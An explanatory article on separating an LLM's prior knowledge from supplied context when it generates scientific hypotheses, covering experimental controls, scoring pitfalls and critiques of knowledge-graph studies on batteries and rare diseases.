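# Prompt or Memory: What Language Models Draw On When They Generate Scientific Hypotheses

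## What is being separated, and the basic tests

A scientific hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction that an experiment could disprove. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write hypotheses in fields from battery materials to rare diseases. Researchers usually give the model material to work from, such as a table of measurements, a set of labelled examples or a list of facts from a database. The hypothesis may be based on this material, or it may be what the model would have written without it, because its training text already covered the subject.

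The difference matters to laboratories that spend months building a database and want to know whether it contributes anything. It also matters because a hypothesis that a model recalls from the literature is less likely to be new. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, noted that when a hypothesis draws on both training and supplied examples, its origin "often remains unclear". In 2025 and 2026 several groups studied the problem experimentally, mostly by changing the supplied material and measuring how the hypotheses changed.

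### Priors, context and triples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the text so far, which begins with the user's prompt, and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Knowledge that a model acquires in training and stores in its weights is called parametric knowledge (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). A model's *parametric prior*, or prior, is what it tends to write because of its training, before it is given any material specific to the task.

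Suppose a researcher asks why a perovskite solar cell (a cell with a cheap crystalline light absorber) loses power in humid air. Most models will answer that water degrades the crystal, and many will suggest a water-repellent coating, since both ideas are common in the research literature. That answer comes from the prior. Priors differ in strength from subject to subject. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that says Harry hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly the two are. The training data contain so much about their enmity that the hug may have little effect on the model's answer. If the prompt says that Susie hugged Alia, the model has little information about the pair except the hug.

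*Context* is task-specific material in the prompt. In many hypothesis studies, it comes from a *knowledge graph*, a set of facts stored as links between named things. Each fact is a *triple*, written as subject, relation, object. A graph for the solar-cell problem might contain (perovskite film, degrades through, moisture uptake) and (water-repellent coating, slows, moisture uptake). In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) build such a graph from a structured record of a battery problem. They turn the record's fields, such as the material, the failure mode and the intervention, into 15 to 18 triples. They then write the triples out in the prompt with the problem statement, so the model reads the graph as ordinary text.

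### Why agreement with the graph proves little

If the graph contains the triple about the coating and the model proposes the coating, the output matches the graph. But the model would very probably have proposed the coating without the graph, so the match is no evidence that it used the triple.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in systems that answer questions and cite documents. A model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital may have read the answer in the document it cites, or it may have recalled the answer and then attached a document that agrees. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second behaviour post-rationalization, and they tested for it in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from the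 model's own answers, added them to documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and ran the questions again. The model then cited the altered documents in 57% of cases, compared with 12% when they added the phrases to random documents. Treating these citations as post-rationalization assumes that the added phrase does not change how the model reaches its answer. The experiment could not check this, and it tested only one model. The result is still a good reason not to accept a matching source as proof that the model used it.

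The same mistake can occur with graph paths. Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) point out in *HypoKG* that a model given a path from an enzyme to a disease can ignore the intermediate steps and write a fluent story from just the names of the enzyme and the disease.

### The comparison in symbols

A model given a question q and a context c draws its output y from the distribution P(y | q, c), and without the context it draws y from P(y | q). The context influences the output to the extent that these two distributions differ.

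Du and colleagues turn the difference into a number, the persuasion score of a context:

ψ(c, q) = Σ P(y | q, c) · log( P(y | q, c) / P(y | q) ), summed over all outputs y

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It equals zero when the context changes nothing. For example, if the model gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5 without context, and a context raises "yes" to 0.9, the score is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the model already gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the same context doesn't change it, the score is zero, even though the context states the answer outright. A question's susceptibility is its average score over many contexts, which measures how easily context moves the model on that question.

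Nobody can sum over every possible hypothesis of a hundred words. Even for short answers, Du and colleagues had to approximate by looking only at the next token. Hypothesis studies therefore draw a sample of outputs under each condition, give every output a score f(y), for example the number of graph facts it mentions, and compare the averages:

effect = E( f(y) | q, c ) − E( f(y) | q )

Comparing sets of hypotheses on a single score is workable but loses information. Two sets can mention the same number of facts and otherwise have little in common, so an effect of zero on one score does not mean the distributions are equal.

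### What each control changes

The *no-context baseline* removes the context entirely but keeps the model, question and settings the same. The difference in results between this baseline and the full condition is the total effect of the context, including the effects of a longer prompt and of any instructions that came with the context.

A *random-context control* uses material of roughly the same length and format from another problem. For example, the solar-cell question might come with sixteen facts about battery recycling. A graph from the wrong problem can make a model perform worse than it does with no graph. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first confirmed that each of six models could recall a fact, then asked questions that needed the fact while showing the model other material.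 The models often failed to use the fact, even when the material had no bearing on the question.

A *shuffled-context control* keeps the same items but scrambles the links between them. In a graph, the experimenter permutes the relation labels, so the prompt might contain a false triple such as (water-repellent coating, causes, moisture uptake). In a table of results, the experimenter can reassign the outcomes.

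The idea is older than prompting. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, applied it to systems that combined a text network with a separate network for reading a graph of everyday facts. They trained each system on the real graph, froze it and then swapped relations between the graph's edges. For one system on the CommonsenseQA test, accuracy was 53.41% for a version with no graph, 56.87% with the real graph and 53.42% with swapped relations, so swapping removed the gain. On the OpenBookQA test, the same three figures were 62.00%, 66.80% and 67.00%, so swapping did not lower accuracy. Comparing only the no-graph and real-graph versions would have made the graph look useful on both tests. Raman and colleagues also blanked out the system's internal summary of the graph on OpenBookQA, and accuracy was still 64.80%,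 so more than half of the gain did not depend on any graph content at the moment of answering.

A small gap between real and shuffled conditions is harder to interpret for a large language model with a strong prior. The model can repair the broken triple about the coating because its training data included many statements that coatings keep water out.

An *outcome-held-out control* removes the triples that state the expected result and keeps the rest. If the graph contains (coated cell, shows, longer life in humid air), a model can produce a reasonable hypothesis by copying that triple. Without it, the model has to infer the result from the material, the failure and the mechanism. The score will drop somewhat just because the model has fewer facts to copy, so a fair comparison scores both conditions only on the facts that remain.

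*Name masking* acts on the model's memory, whereas the other controls act on what the prompt supplies. The experimenter replaces real names with neutral labels that give the model nothing specific to recall, so "perovskite film" becomes "material A", and leaves the relations or the data intact. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a benchmark of 300 tasks, replacing terminology from the source papers with descriptions of each variable's role in the experiment. Masking also removes background knowledge that any chemist would rightly use, so a fall in quality after masking does not show that the original hypothesis was mere recall.

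### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a graph contains 16 facts about the solar-cell problem. A scorer counts how many of the 16 an output mentions in the right role, so "a coating that keeps moisture out" counts but the bare word "coating" does not. The scorer uses the same 16 facts whatever the model received, which is called fixed-reference scoring. If the scorer instead compared each output with the graph the model received, the no-graph output would have nothing to match, and the wrong-graph output would earn credit for repeating facts about battery recycling.

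On average, outputs mention 6 facts with no graph, 5 with a wrong graph, 9 with a shuffled graph and 12 with the real one.

| Comparison | Difference | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Real graph minus no graph | 12 − 6 = 6 | Adding the graph, along with everything that came with it, changed the output |
| Wrong graph minus no graph | 5 − 6 = −1 | A block of unrelated triples does not help, and may distract slightly |
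| Real graph minus wrong graph | 12 − 5 = 7 | The content of this particular graph matters, beyond the presence of some graph |
| Shuffled graph minus wrong graph | 9 − 5 = 4 | The right names help even when the relations are wrong |
| Real graph minus shuffled graph | 12 − 9 = 3 | Correct relations add something that the names alone do not supply |

The changes from no graph to wrong graph (−1), from wrong to shuffled (+4), and from shuffled to real (+3) sum to a gain of six facts. An experimenter who compared the real graph only with no graph would report that gain and might credit all of it to the graph's structure. Comparing the real graph with the shuffled one supports crediting structure with only about three facts, and even that figure depends on the scorer. If the scorer had counted bare names, the shuffled graph might have scored as well as the real one without any change in the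 model's behaviour.

### Facts available from both sources

Dividing 6 by 16 gives 37.5%, the share of the graph that the model reaches when it has no graph. This figure does not measure how much of the hypothesis comes from memory when the model has the graph.

One problem is that the counts don't identify the facts. The six facts from the no-graph outputs need not all be among the twelve. If each average is treated as a single set of facts, the two sets must share at least 2 facts, since there are only 16 in all, and can share at most 6. The real graph may therefore have added 6 to 10 facts and displaced 0 to 4. Matching the outputs fact by fact would determine the actual numbers.

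Matching leaves a larger problem unsolved. Suppose that all six are among the twelve, and that one of them is the fact about the coating. The model then has this fact in both its memory and the prompt. If the graph is removed, the fact stays because memory supplies it. If someone could erase the memory instead, the fact would stay because the graph supplies it. Each source would therefore appear to contribute nothing when tested alone, even though removing both would make the fact disappear. This may be true of six of the twelve facts, and the removal test cannot show whether the model read them or recalled them.

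Information theory has a vocabulary for this. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several sources give about a target into parts that never go below zero. For two sources there are four parts. In the terms of Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, redundant information is available from every source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the sources taken together. With memory and graph as the sources:

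- memory alone gives the redundant part plus memory's unique part;
- the graph alone gives the redundant part plus the graph's unique part;
- both together give all four parts.

That makes three measurable quantities and four unknowns, so even a perfect experiment would need a further definition of redundancy to solve for them. Actual experiments provide less information, because nobody can switch off a model's memory cleanly. The no-context comparison measures the graph's unique part plus the synergy. That sum includes facts that depend on both memory and the graph, such as one the model could produce only by joining a triple to something in its memory.

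The no-graph score reflects information in the question as well as the model's memory. If the problem statement mentions humid air and falling power, a model can restate those facts without recalling anything about perovskites.

Measurements of a model's internal state can partly separate memory from context even when both give the same answer. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, call the context supportive in such cases. Earlier work had placed memory and context at opposite ends of a single direction in the internal state, which made a strong influence from both look the same as a weak influence from both. Islam and colleagues instead fitted two directions and found that the internal state lay closer to the memory direction in supportive cases and closer to the context direction in conflicts. Their three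 models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and wrote short explanations of quiz answers, so the finding is at most a hint about long hypotheses from much larger systems.

### Retrieved, changed, improved, true

Discussions of grounded generation often fail to distinguish four questions: whether the system retrieved the right context, whether the context changed the output, whether it made the output better, and whether the hypothesis is true.

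Retrieval is the search step. Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments skip it and paste the context directly into the prompt, so they measure how a model uses good material but don't test whether a search tool would have found it. The differences in the solar-cell example all concern change.

Context can change a model's output and make it worse, so improvement needs a separate measure of quality. Okonkwo and colleagues found that hypotheses written from the two endpoints alone earned higher total ratings than those written from the full path, though they were less well grounded in the evidence. Relevant context can even make a model less likely to answer. Cheng and colleagues posed biology questions that required one fact from memory and one from the prompt. When they supplied the prompt fact, the share of "unknown" answers from Llama 3.1-70B rose from about 24% to 63%. The share also rose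 for four of the other five models, but fell for OpenAI's o1. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026), in which models judge whether a hypothesis is feasible, counts how often partial evidence leaves a model less accurate than no evidence.

Whether a hypothesis is true is a separate question from whether it came from the prompt or from memory. A model can follow a mistaken graph faithfully and be wrong, or ignore a good graph and be right from memory. Xie and colleagues test for truth in a constructed world where they know the answer. They derive a mechanism from published papers, use it to generate data, show the model part of the data and ask for an explanation. A separate model then reads only the explanation and predicts whether a response will rise, fall or stay level under conditions that the first model never saw. Because this second model has its own prior, they also give it empty and mismatched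 explanations to see how well it scores without help. This tests whether an explanation is true of the constructed mechanism, which is a narrower question than whether it is true of nature, but one whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

### Length, instructions and noise

Prompt length is the most obvious of three confounds that can produce a difference between conditions even when the content of the context has no effect. In one experiment by Sourav and colleagues, the full-graph context was about 21 times as long as the no-graph one, and a longer prompt may by itself lead to a longer, more detailed answer that mentions more facts. Researchers usually control for this with random and shuffled graphs of matching size.

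Added instructions are easier to overlook. A prompt with a graph tends to include a sentence on how to use the graph that the no-graph prompt lacks. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how much the wording of instructions can change models' answers. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were given a false statement followed by a factual question. With the same context, they repeated the false statement nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. A shuffled control guards against this problem if the experimenter keeps the instructions word for word and scrambles only the facts, as Okonkwo and colleagues did.

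Sampling noise also affects the results, because a model that picks its tokens at random will write different hypotheses from the same prompt. When Sourav and colleagues repeated their graph prompts, the share of supplied graph items in the output varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.09, or about one fact in sixteen. The difference between two single outputs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 facts, so the −1 for the wrong graph in the solar-cell example would not be evidence of an effect. Averaged over 100 problems, the standard deviation falls to about 0.14 facts, and an average difference of −1 would be a real effect. The choice of context adds more randomness, since one wrong graph may distract the model more than another. *Experiments or Outcomes?* addresses this by drawing five random subsets of the evidence for every hypothesis and setting.

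## Battery materials: replacing, scrambling and shrinking the graph

Sourav and colleagues ran most of these controls on a single set of 100 battery problems. They built a graph for each problem and asked three models for hypotheses: Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. The main conclusion, which they call the compressive knowledge graph hypothesis, is that a small part of a graph can have much the same effect on a model as the whole. They also found that models reproduce much of a graph without being given it.

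### The problems and the conditions

One of the problems is that metal–iodine batteries lose capacity because iodine compounds called polyiodides dissolve and migrate inside the cell. The graph includes this failure, an intervention (a porous carbon host, doped with nitrogen and phosphorus and coated with an ammonium compound), a mechanism (the host binds the polyiodides chemically and confines them physically), the properties that should improve, and the outcome (less self-discharge and a more stable cell). The other graphs follow the same pattern.

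The main run had eleven conditions and produced 3,300 hypotheses. One condition had no graph. Most of the others used the real graph but varied the number of triples, the detail of the relation labels, and the length of the paths. Two others were a random control, which used the graph of another battery problem, and a shuffled control. Follow-up experiments reduced the graph to its names without relations, its relations with the names masked, or subsets of one, two, four or eight triples.

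### Four scores

*Triple recall* is the share of triples in a graph G whose object appears in the hypothesis y:

recall(y, G) = triples in G whose object appears in y / all triples in G

*Triple coverage* works on single words. It pools the content words of all the objects in the graph, written terms(O), and takes the share that the hypothesis also uses:

coverage(y, G) = |terms(O) ∩ terms(y)| / |terms(O)|

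*Relation fidelity* depends on cue words. Each triple has a role, such as failure, intervention, mechanism or outcome, and each role has a short list of cues. "Because", "via" and "through" are cues for a mechanism, "coating" and "doping" for an intervention, "improve" and "reduce" for an outcome. The score is the share of the roles R in the graph for which the hypothesis contains at least one cue:

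fidelity(y, G) = (1/|R|) · Σ 1[y contains a cue for r], summed over the roles r in R

*Semantic distance* compares two hypotheses with each other. A sentence encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers e(y), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual formula is

d(y, y′) = 1 − cos( e(y), e(y′) )

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. Sourav and colleagues mostly measured the distance to the hypothesis that the same model wrote with the full graph.

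### Why the reference graph has to stay fixed

Recall, coverage and fidelity all compare a hypothesis with a graph, and the choice of graph can reverse a result. In provided-graph scoring, G is the graph included in the prompt. Mistral-7B's recall under this scoring was 1.000 when it received only the top-ranked triple, 0.846 with eight triples and 0.717 with the full graph. These scores correspond to one fact, about seven facts and between eleven and twelve facts. Recall fell even though the model mentioned more facts each time, because the number of facts in the prompt grew faster.

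The same effect could explain why Gemini's recall was 0.101 higher with a sparse graph than with a medium one. Sourav and colleagues suggest that stronger models do best with a few high-value facts, but under provided-graph scoring a smaller graph would tend to score higher anyway, a bias that fixed-reference scoring avoids.

When the prompt contains no graph, Sourav and colleagues set the provided-graph scores to zero by convention, and they warn against reading these zeros as a judgment of the output. But their headline gains over the no-graph condition appear to use the zeros. Gemini's gain in coverage, for example, is 0.757. If the no-graph score was set to zero, that number is just Gemini's coverage with the graph, and the calculation doesn't include the hypotheses Gemini wrote without one.

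A faulty baseline can also make a graph look harmful. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models on factual questions and scored the overlap between their answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. In an early comparison, Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts when the prompt included a graph, but let them use their own knowledge when it didn't. The graph seemed to lower scores on questions that needed three or four facts. Canedo retracted the finding after giving both conditions the same instruction.

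Using the strict instruction in both conditions creates a different problem, because it tells the models not to use what they already know. With no facts in the prompt, the six models scored 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 when the instruction forbade it. The lower score mostly reflects the models following the instruction, so measuring their prior knowledge requires allowing them to use it in both conditions. When Canedo allowed this, the models scored 0.627 with the right graph, 0.299 with no graph and 0.231 with a graph from an unrelated question.

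### What the gains over a random graph measure

Gemini's recall was 0.290 higher with the real graph than with a random one, compared with gains of 0.038 for Llama and 0.008 for Mistral. Sourav and colleagues conclude that how useful a graph is depends on the model, with Gemini responding strongly to the real graph, Llama responding less, and Mistral making weak and brittle use of it. The detailed results support a narrower claim about Gemini and cast doubt on the figures for Llama and Mistral.

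By the definitions above, recall in the random condition is measured against the random graph. The 0.290 difference therefore means that Gemini repeated more of a relevant graph than of an irrelevant one. It does not measure how many correct facts the real graph added. Gemini's coverage was 0.757 with the real graph and 0.501 with the random one, so it still used about half of the content words from a graph about a different problem.

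Mistral's figure probably reflects a fault in the run. If the no-graph score is zero, Mistral's average coverage with the real graph was 0.0054, yet the same model covered 0.640 of the full graph in a follow-up experiment. The significance test suggests that the two conditions may have differed on only one problem. Sourav and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the per-problem differences many times and counted how often the average was at least as large as the real one. The p-value for Mistral's 0.008 was 1.0000, which the test gives when only one difference is nonzero, because flipping a single sign cannot change the size of the average.

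The confidence interval, which comes from resampling the 100 problems with replacement many times, fits the same explanation. It runs from 0 to 0.024, exactly what a single problem with a difference of 0.8 would produce, since that problem would appear between zero and three times in most resamples. Mistral therefore seems to have scored zero on the other 99 problems with either graph, perhaps because its outputs were empty or the scorer could not read them. Llama's coverage in the main run was also very low, at 0.062.

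Sourav and colleagues also ran a smaller check that sampled the same prompts repeatedly, and it gives a better comparison for these two models. Llama's recall was 0.857 with the full real graph and 0.875 with a random one, and Mistral's was 0.815 and 0.825. Both models repeated about as much of an irrelevant graph as of a relevant one. They drew heavily on the prompt but did very little to filter it for relevance, which is almost the opposite of what the headline figures suggest.

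Sourav and colleagues also report a variance ratio, which is how much a model's hypotheses for one problem vary across graph conditions, divided by how much its hypotheses vary between problems. The ratio was 0.31 for Gemini, 0.38 for Llama and 0.51 for Mistral, so the problem affected all three models' hypotheses more than the graph did. The graph had the largest relative effect on Mistral's hypotheses, although Mistral had the smallest recall gain. Faulty outputs would distort this ratio too, so the order of the three models is not reliable.

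### Scrambled relations and cue words

Scrambling the relation labels did not reduce Gemini's recall, which was 0.038 higher with the shuffled graph than with the real one. This makes sense, because the shuffled graph contains all the same names. But Gemini's relation fidelity fell by 0.187. Llama showed no significant difference on any score.

Mistral's fidelity was 0.080 higher with the shuffled graph, which contradicts the text's description of the model as "strongly degraded by shuffled structure". The increase may not mean that scrambling helped, since about a dozen readable outputs in the shuffled condition, against one in the real condition, would be enough to produce it.

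Gemini's result is harder to dismiss, but the scoring method limits what it can show. Permuting the labels leaves the set of roles in the graph unchanged, so the scorer looks for the same cue words before and after. It doesn't check whether the hypothesis connects the right intervention to the right failure. The sentence "a coating will reduce degradation through better stability" contains cues for an intervention, an outcome, a failure and a mechanism, but explains almost nothing. The fall of 0.187 shows that scrambling the relations changed how Gemini wrote, but it is weaker evidence that Gemini understood the correct relations. Okonkwo and colleagues used a more direct measure for their shuffled biochemical paths, judges' ratings of how well a hypothesis keeps to its evidence.

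Two other conditions suggest that fidelity depends little on the facts in a graph. Gemini's fidelity was only 0.003 higher with the real graph than with a random one, presumably because graphs of different battery problems contain the same roles. When the prompt kept the relation labels but masked every name, which removed the battery facts, Mistral scored 0.574, compared with 0.596 for the full graph.

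Sourav and colleagues also report near-zero scores when the prompt gives names without relations, and they conclude that exposure to scientific terms cannot explain the effect of a graph. Fidelity is zero by definition in this condition because the graph has no relations. But Mistral's coverage was also 0.000, although the prompt listed the words that coverage counts. A model that repeats most of a graph when the relations are present, and even when they are scrambled, is unlikely to omit all of those words when the relations are removed, so the zero looks more like an effect of the scoring than of the missing relations.

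Word-matching scores have similar problems in another benchmark. *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,645 materials problems taken from published papers, with the same kinds of fields as the battery graphs. One of its scores, alignment, measures how well a hypothesis addresses the stated problem, largely by comparing wording. Rewriting outputs to mirror the problem statement raised this score by 0.133, and adding jargon raised it by 0.068, although both changes lowered the benchmark's overall score. The hypotheses from the published papers scored 0.110 for alignment, lower than those from every AI system in the comparison. A real hypothesis can be narrow and use words that do not appear in the problem.

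### What the models recover without the graph

Fixed-reference scores give some idea of what a model can produce without the graph. For three worked examples, Sourav and colleagues report relation fidelity against the full graph and the gain over the no-graph output. Subtracting the gain gives the no-graph score. On the metal–iodine problem, Gemini's fidelity rose from 0.2 without a graph to 1.0 with one, and Mistral's rose from 0.2 to 0.6. On a problem about lithium-ion anodes that swell and crumble, Llama's rose from 0.4 to 1.0. These are among the best cases for each model's preferred kind of graph, so the average gain is probably smaller.

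A ranking experiment on 30 problems gives an indirect estimate of recall. Llama received one triple and scored 0.396 against the full graph, which is just over 6 of about 16 triples. Mistral received two and scored 0.345, or about 5.5 triples. Beyond those in the prompt, roughly five of Llama's triples and three or four of Mistral's, between a fifth and a third of the graph, must therefore have come from the problem statement, from memory, or from overlap in wording between triples.

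This is an upper limit on the prior's share, since the problem statement often names the battery type and the failure. Two hypotheses about a polymer-gel electrolyte show how hard it is to separate the prior from the problem statement. Without the graph, the model proposed "tailored amphiphilic additives" to disrupt the dense layer of charge at the electrode and lower the resistance there. With the graph, it proposed a low-molecular-weight fluorinated ether to disrupt the same layer. The mechanism was already in the first version and could have come from the question or from training, so the only clear effect of the graph was on the choice of additive.

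### Half a graph

To test compression, Sourav and colleagues ranked the triples in each graph and gave the model only the top one, two, four or eight, with eight being about half of a typical graph. Each triple's score was the share of its object's words that also appeared in the problem statement, multiplied by 1.3 if the triple described a failure, an intervention or a mechanism.

As the subset grew, the hypotheses moved closer to those written with the full graph. In the 30-problem experiment, Llama's semantic distance from its full-graph hypothesis was 0.383 with one triple, 0.341 with four and 0.178 with eight. Mistral's fell from 0.397 with one triple to 0.117 with eight. Most of the change came between four and eight triples, so half a graph came much closer than a quarter to reproducing the full graph's effect. A second sentence encoder gave the same pattern. The outputs of two larger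 Mistral models, with 12 and 22 billion parameters, also moved closer to their full-graph versions, but larger models did not consistently need fewer triples.

The choice of triples made surprisingly little difference. Sourav and colleagues compared their ranking with random subsets and with three measures of a triple's position in the graph: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest route between other items, and PageRank, the measure that Google first used to rank web pages. With eight triples, all five methods gave Llama a fixed-reference recall between 0.77 and 0.80. The random subsets did best at every size:

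| Triples supplied | Llama, ranked | Llama, random | Mistral, ranked | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.506 | 0.345 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.608 | 0.467 | 0.564 |
| 8 | 0.771 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.771 |

With 30 problems, sampling noise in these differences is about 0.02, so the gaps of nearly 0.1 at two and four triples are probably real. A likely reason is that the ranking formula favours triples that share words with the problem statement, which the model has already read, so a random triple is more likely to contain something new.

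Sourav and colleagues attribute the compression to redundancy, because a graph contains several routes to a similar hypothesis. The counts fit this explanation, since Llama recovered about 12 of 16 with eight ranked triples, so at least four came from outside the subset. But some of this redundancy is between the graph and the question or the model's memory. A graph would also compress well if the model could guess most of its contents.

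Random subsets can also include part of the proposed solution by chance. Suppose 3 of the 16 triples state that solution, one each for the intervention, mechanism and outcome. A random eight would include at least one of them 90% of the time, and a random four 61% of the time. The model could then build much of the solution around what it received.

In question answering, by contrast, the choice of triples matters a great deal. When Canedo replaced up to about half of each graph's 50 triples with facts about unrelated things but kept the ones that lead to the answer, the average score changed by only 0.003. Removing the triples that lead to the answer took away most of the graph's benefit. A factual question has one correct answer and usually needs particular facts to reach it, whereas a battery hypothesis can be close in meaning to the full-graph version without using any particular triple.

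### Removed and falsified triples

Sourav and colleagues also removed selected triples from an otherwise complete graph. For all three models, removing peripheral triples changed the output more than removing bridge triples, which connect the graph's main parts. Gemini's output moved by a semantic distance of 0.103 after peripheral removals and 0.075 after bridge removals, and Llama's by 0.058 and 0.031. If position in the graph determined importance, bridge removals should have had the largest effect. Removing triples that state outcomes, or that bear directly on the task, often had larger effects.

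In a further experiment on 50 problems, the researchers added false triples to the graph. False triples that were highly relevant to the problem changed the hypothesis more, and lowered triple recall more, than those of little relevance. This is some of the study's best evidence that the prompt influences the output. A false triple contradicts what the model knows, so memory is unlikely to explain a hypothesis that moves toward the triple's claim. However, a change in the hypothesis's meaning does not show that the model accepted the false claim, because the model could instead have become vaguer or avoided the subject.

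### One rater and five examples

One materials-science postdoc provided the only human assessment, rating hypotheses for five problems from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition had produced each one. Alignment with the problem averaged 3.2 with no graph, 4.0 with eight triples and 4.2 with the full graph. Faithfulness to the evidence averaged 2.0, 3.8 and 4.0, in the same order. The rater preferred the full-graph hypothesis to the no-graph one for all five problems, and the eight-triple hypothesis to the no-graph one for four.

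In each of the five problems, triple recall was 1.0 with the full graph and 0.0 without it. The zeros may again have been assigned by convention rather than measured, because in one of the five, the polymer-gel problem, the hypotheses generated with and without the graph describe nearly the same mechanism. The ratings suggest that perfect recall of a graph can accompany a more specific hypothesis. They can't be used to estimate how often a graph helps, because Sourav and colleagues chose these problems from cases where the full graph had helped, and they treat the ratings only as a qualitative check.

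The faithfulness rating also favours the graph by design, because the rater judged whether each hypothesis was true to the supplied graph facts, which the no-graph model never saw.

### Removing the outcome leaves the solution

Each graph includes triples for the outcome claimed in its source record. For their outcome-held-out control, Sourav and colleagues removed these triples and ran Gemini and Llama again, once with the rest of the graph and once with only the top eight remaining triples.

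| Model | Context | Relation fidelity | Mechanism and intervention coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Full graph | 0.580 | 0.075 |
| Gemini | Full graph without outcomes | 0.439 | 0.075 |
| Gemini | Top eight without outcomes | 0.458 | 0.073 |
| Llama | Full graph | 0.677 | 0.107 |
| Llama | Full graph without outcomes | 0.511 | 0.093 |
| Llama | Top eight without outcomes | 0.550 | 0.110 |

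They conclude that outcome triples matter a great deal but that leaked outcomes don't fully explain the compression result. Eight triples seem to work about as well as the full graph once the outcomes are removed from both. It is less clear how much the models lost without the outcomes, because fidelity is defined over the roles in the supplied graph. Removing the outcomes also removes the role that is easiest to satisfy, since few hypotheses avoid words like "improve" and "reduce".

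Suppose a graph has five roles and every hypothesis contains an outcome cue. Gemini's score of 0.580 is then 2.9 roles out of 5. Without the outcome role, the same text would score 1.9 out of 4, or 0.475. On these assumptions, about three-quarters of Gemini's fall and half of Llama's would occur without any change in what the models wrote. Coverage of mechanisms and interventions barely changed, but it was only 0.075 for Gemini and 0.107 for Llama with the full graph, so it could not have fallen much.

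A more basic flaw is that the remaining triples still contain the answer. *Matter to Mechanism* divides the same kinds of fields into a problem side (battery system, component and failure) and a solution side (intervention, mechanism, target property and claimed outcome), and it gives AI systems only the problem side.

One of its examples is a lithium-ion cathode that retains its capacity poorly because lithium moves through it slowly, it conducts electricity poorly and it loses oxygen. The solution is to add fluorine, mill the particles smaller and coat them with carbon. According to the mechanism field, fluorine helps lithium move and reduces oxygen loss, smaller particles shorten the lithium's path, and carbon improves conduction. The outcome is better capacity, faster charging and discharging, and more stable cycling. If an experimenter removed only the outcome, a model could fill it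 in without any difficult inference, by copying the three interventions and their explanations and adding that the battery should work better.

A stricter control would remove the whole solution side of each graph. In this study, that would leave mostly the battery system, the component and the failure, which are usually in the problem statement already. These graphs may contain very little besides the question and the answer. The experiment can therefore show that models carry a supplied solution into their hypotheses, but not whether a graph helps them find one.

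Limited evidence suggests that context helps less when it does not contain the solution. In *Matter to Mechanism*, Gemini had an average overall score of 0.3877 when it also retrieved related material and 0.3878 when it did not. The scores rely heavily on wording, so they could miss a real improvement, and a better search might have found more useful material. A fairer test would use a graph built from other papers, ideally ones published before the solution was known, as in date-held-out tests.

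## Enzymes and rare diseases: the full path or only its two ends

Okonkwo and colleagues built their benchmark, HypoKG, from chains of database facts, whereas the battery graphs came from published solutions. Each chain links a human enzyme to a rare disease, and the two almost never appear together in the literature. Six models wrote hypotheses from the whole chain and, for comparison, from only the names of the enzyme and the disease.

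The names alone earned higher total scores, but the full chain did slightly better on *evidence proportionality*, how well the strength of a claim matches the evidence the model received. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the steps between enzyme and disease keep models to claims that the evidence supports. Language models assigned most of the scores behind this conclusion, and they applied different rules to different conditions.

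### Paths and prompts

The graph combines three databases. KEGG records the genes and metabolites in each biochemical pathway, Rhea lists reactions, and UniProt describes proteins and the diseases associated with them. From 8,000 candidate paths, Okonkwo and colleagues chose 550 that covered as many enzymes and diseases as possible. For 520 of these, a PubMed search found no paper that mentioned both ends of the path.

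Three experts reviewed the paths and rejected none, but they classed only about 40% as directly supported at every step. The others pass through nodes with very many links, such as pyruvate carboxylase deficiency, where one or more steps may mean little biologically. These paths may not be causal even if every database entry in them is correct.

Each model wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four prompts, which makes 550 × 6 × 4 = 13,200:

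- The source-only prompt named the enzyme and asked for a testable link to any disease mechanism.
- The compression prompt gave the full path and told the model to build a hypothesis around its most specific and meaningful step.
- The interpretation prompt also gave the full path, but told the model to write a short rationale about strong and weak steps before the hypothesis.
- The endpoint-only prompt named the enzyme and the disease and left out everything between them.

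Of the four prompts, source-only is the closest to the no-context baseline, but it is a weak comparison for the full path. The path names the target disease, which the source-only prompt omits, so even a path full of meaningless steps would make the output more relevant. The endpoint-only prompt also names the disease, so it differs from the full path mainly in leaving out the intermediate steps.

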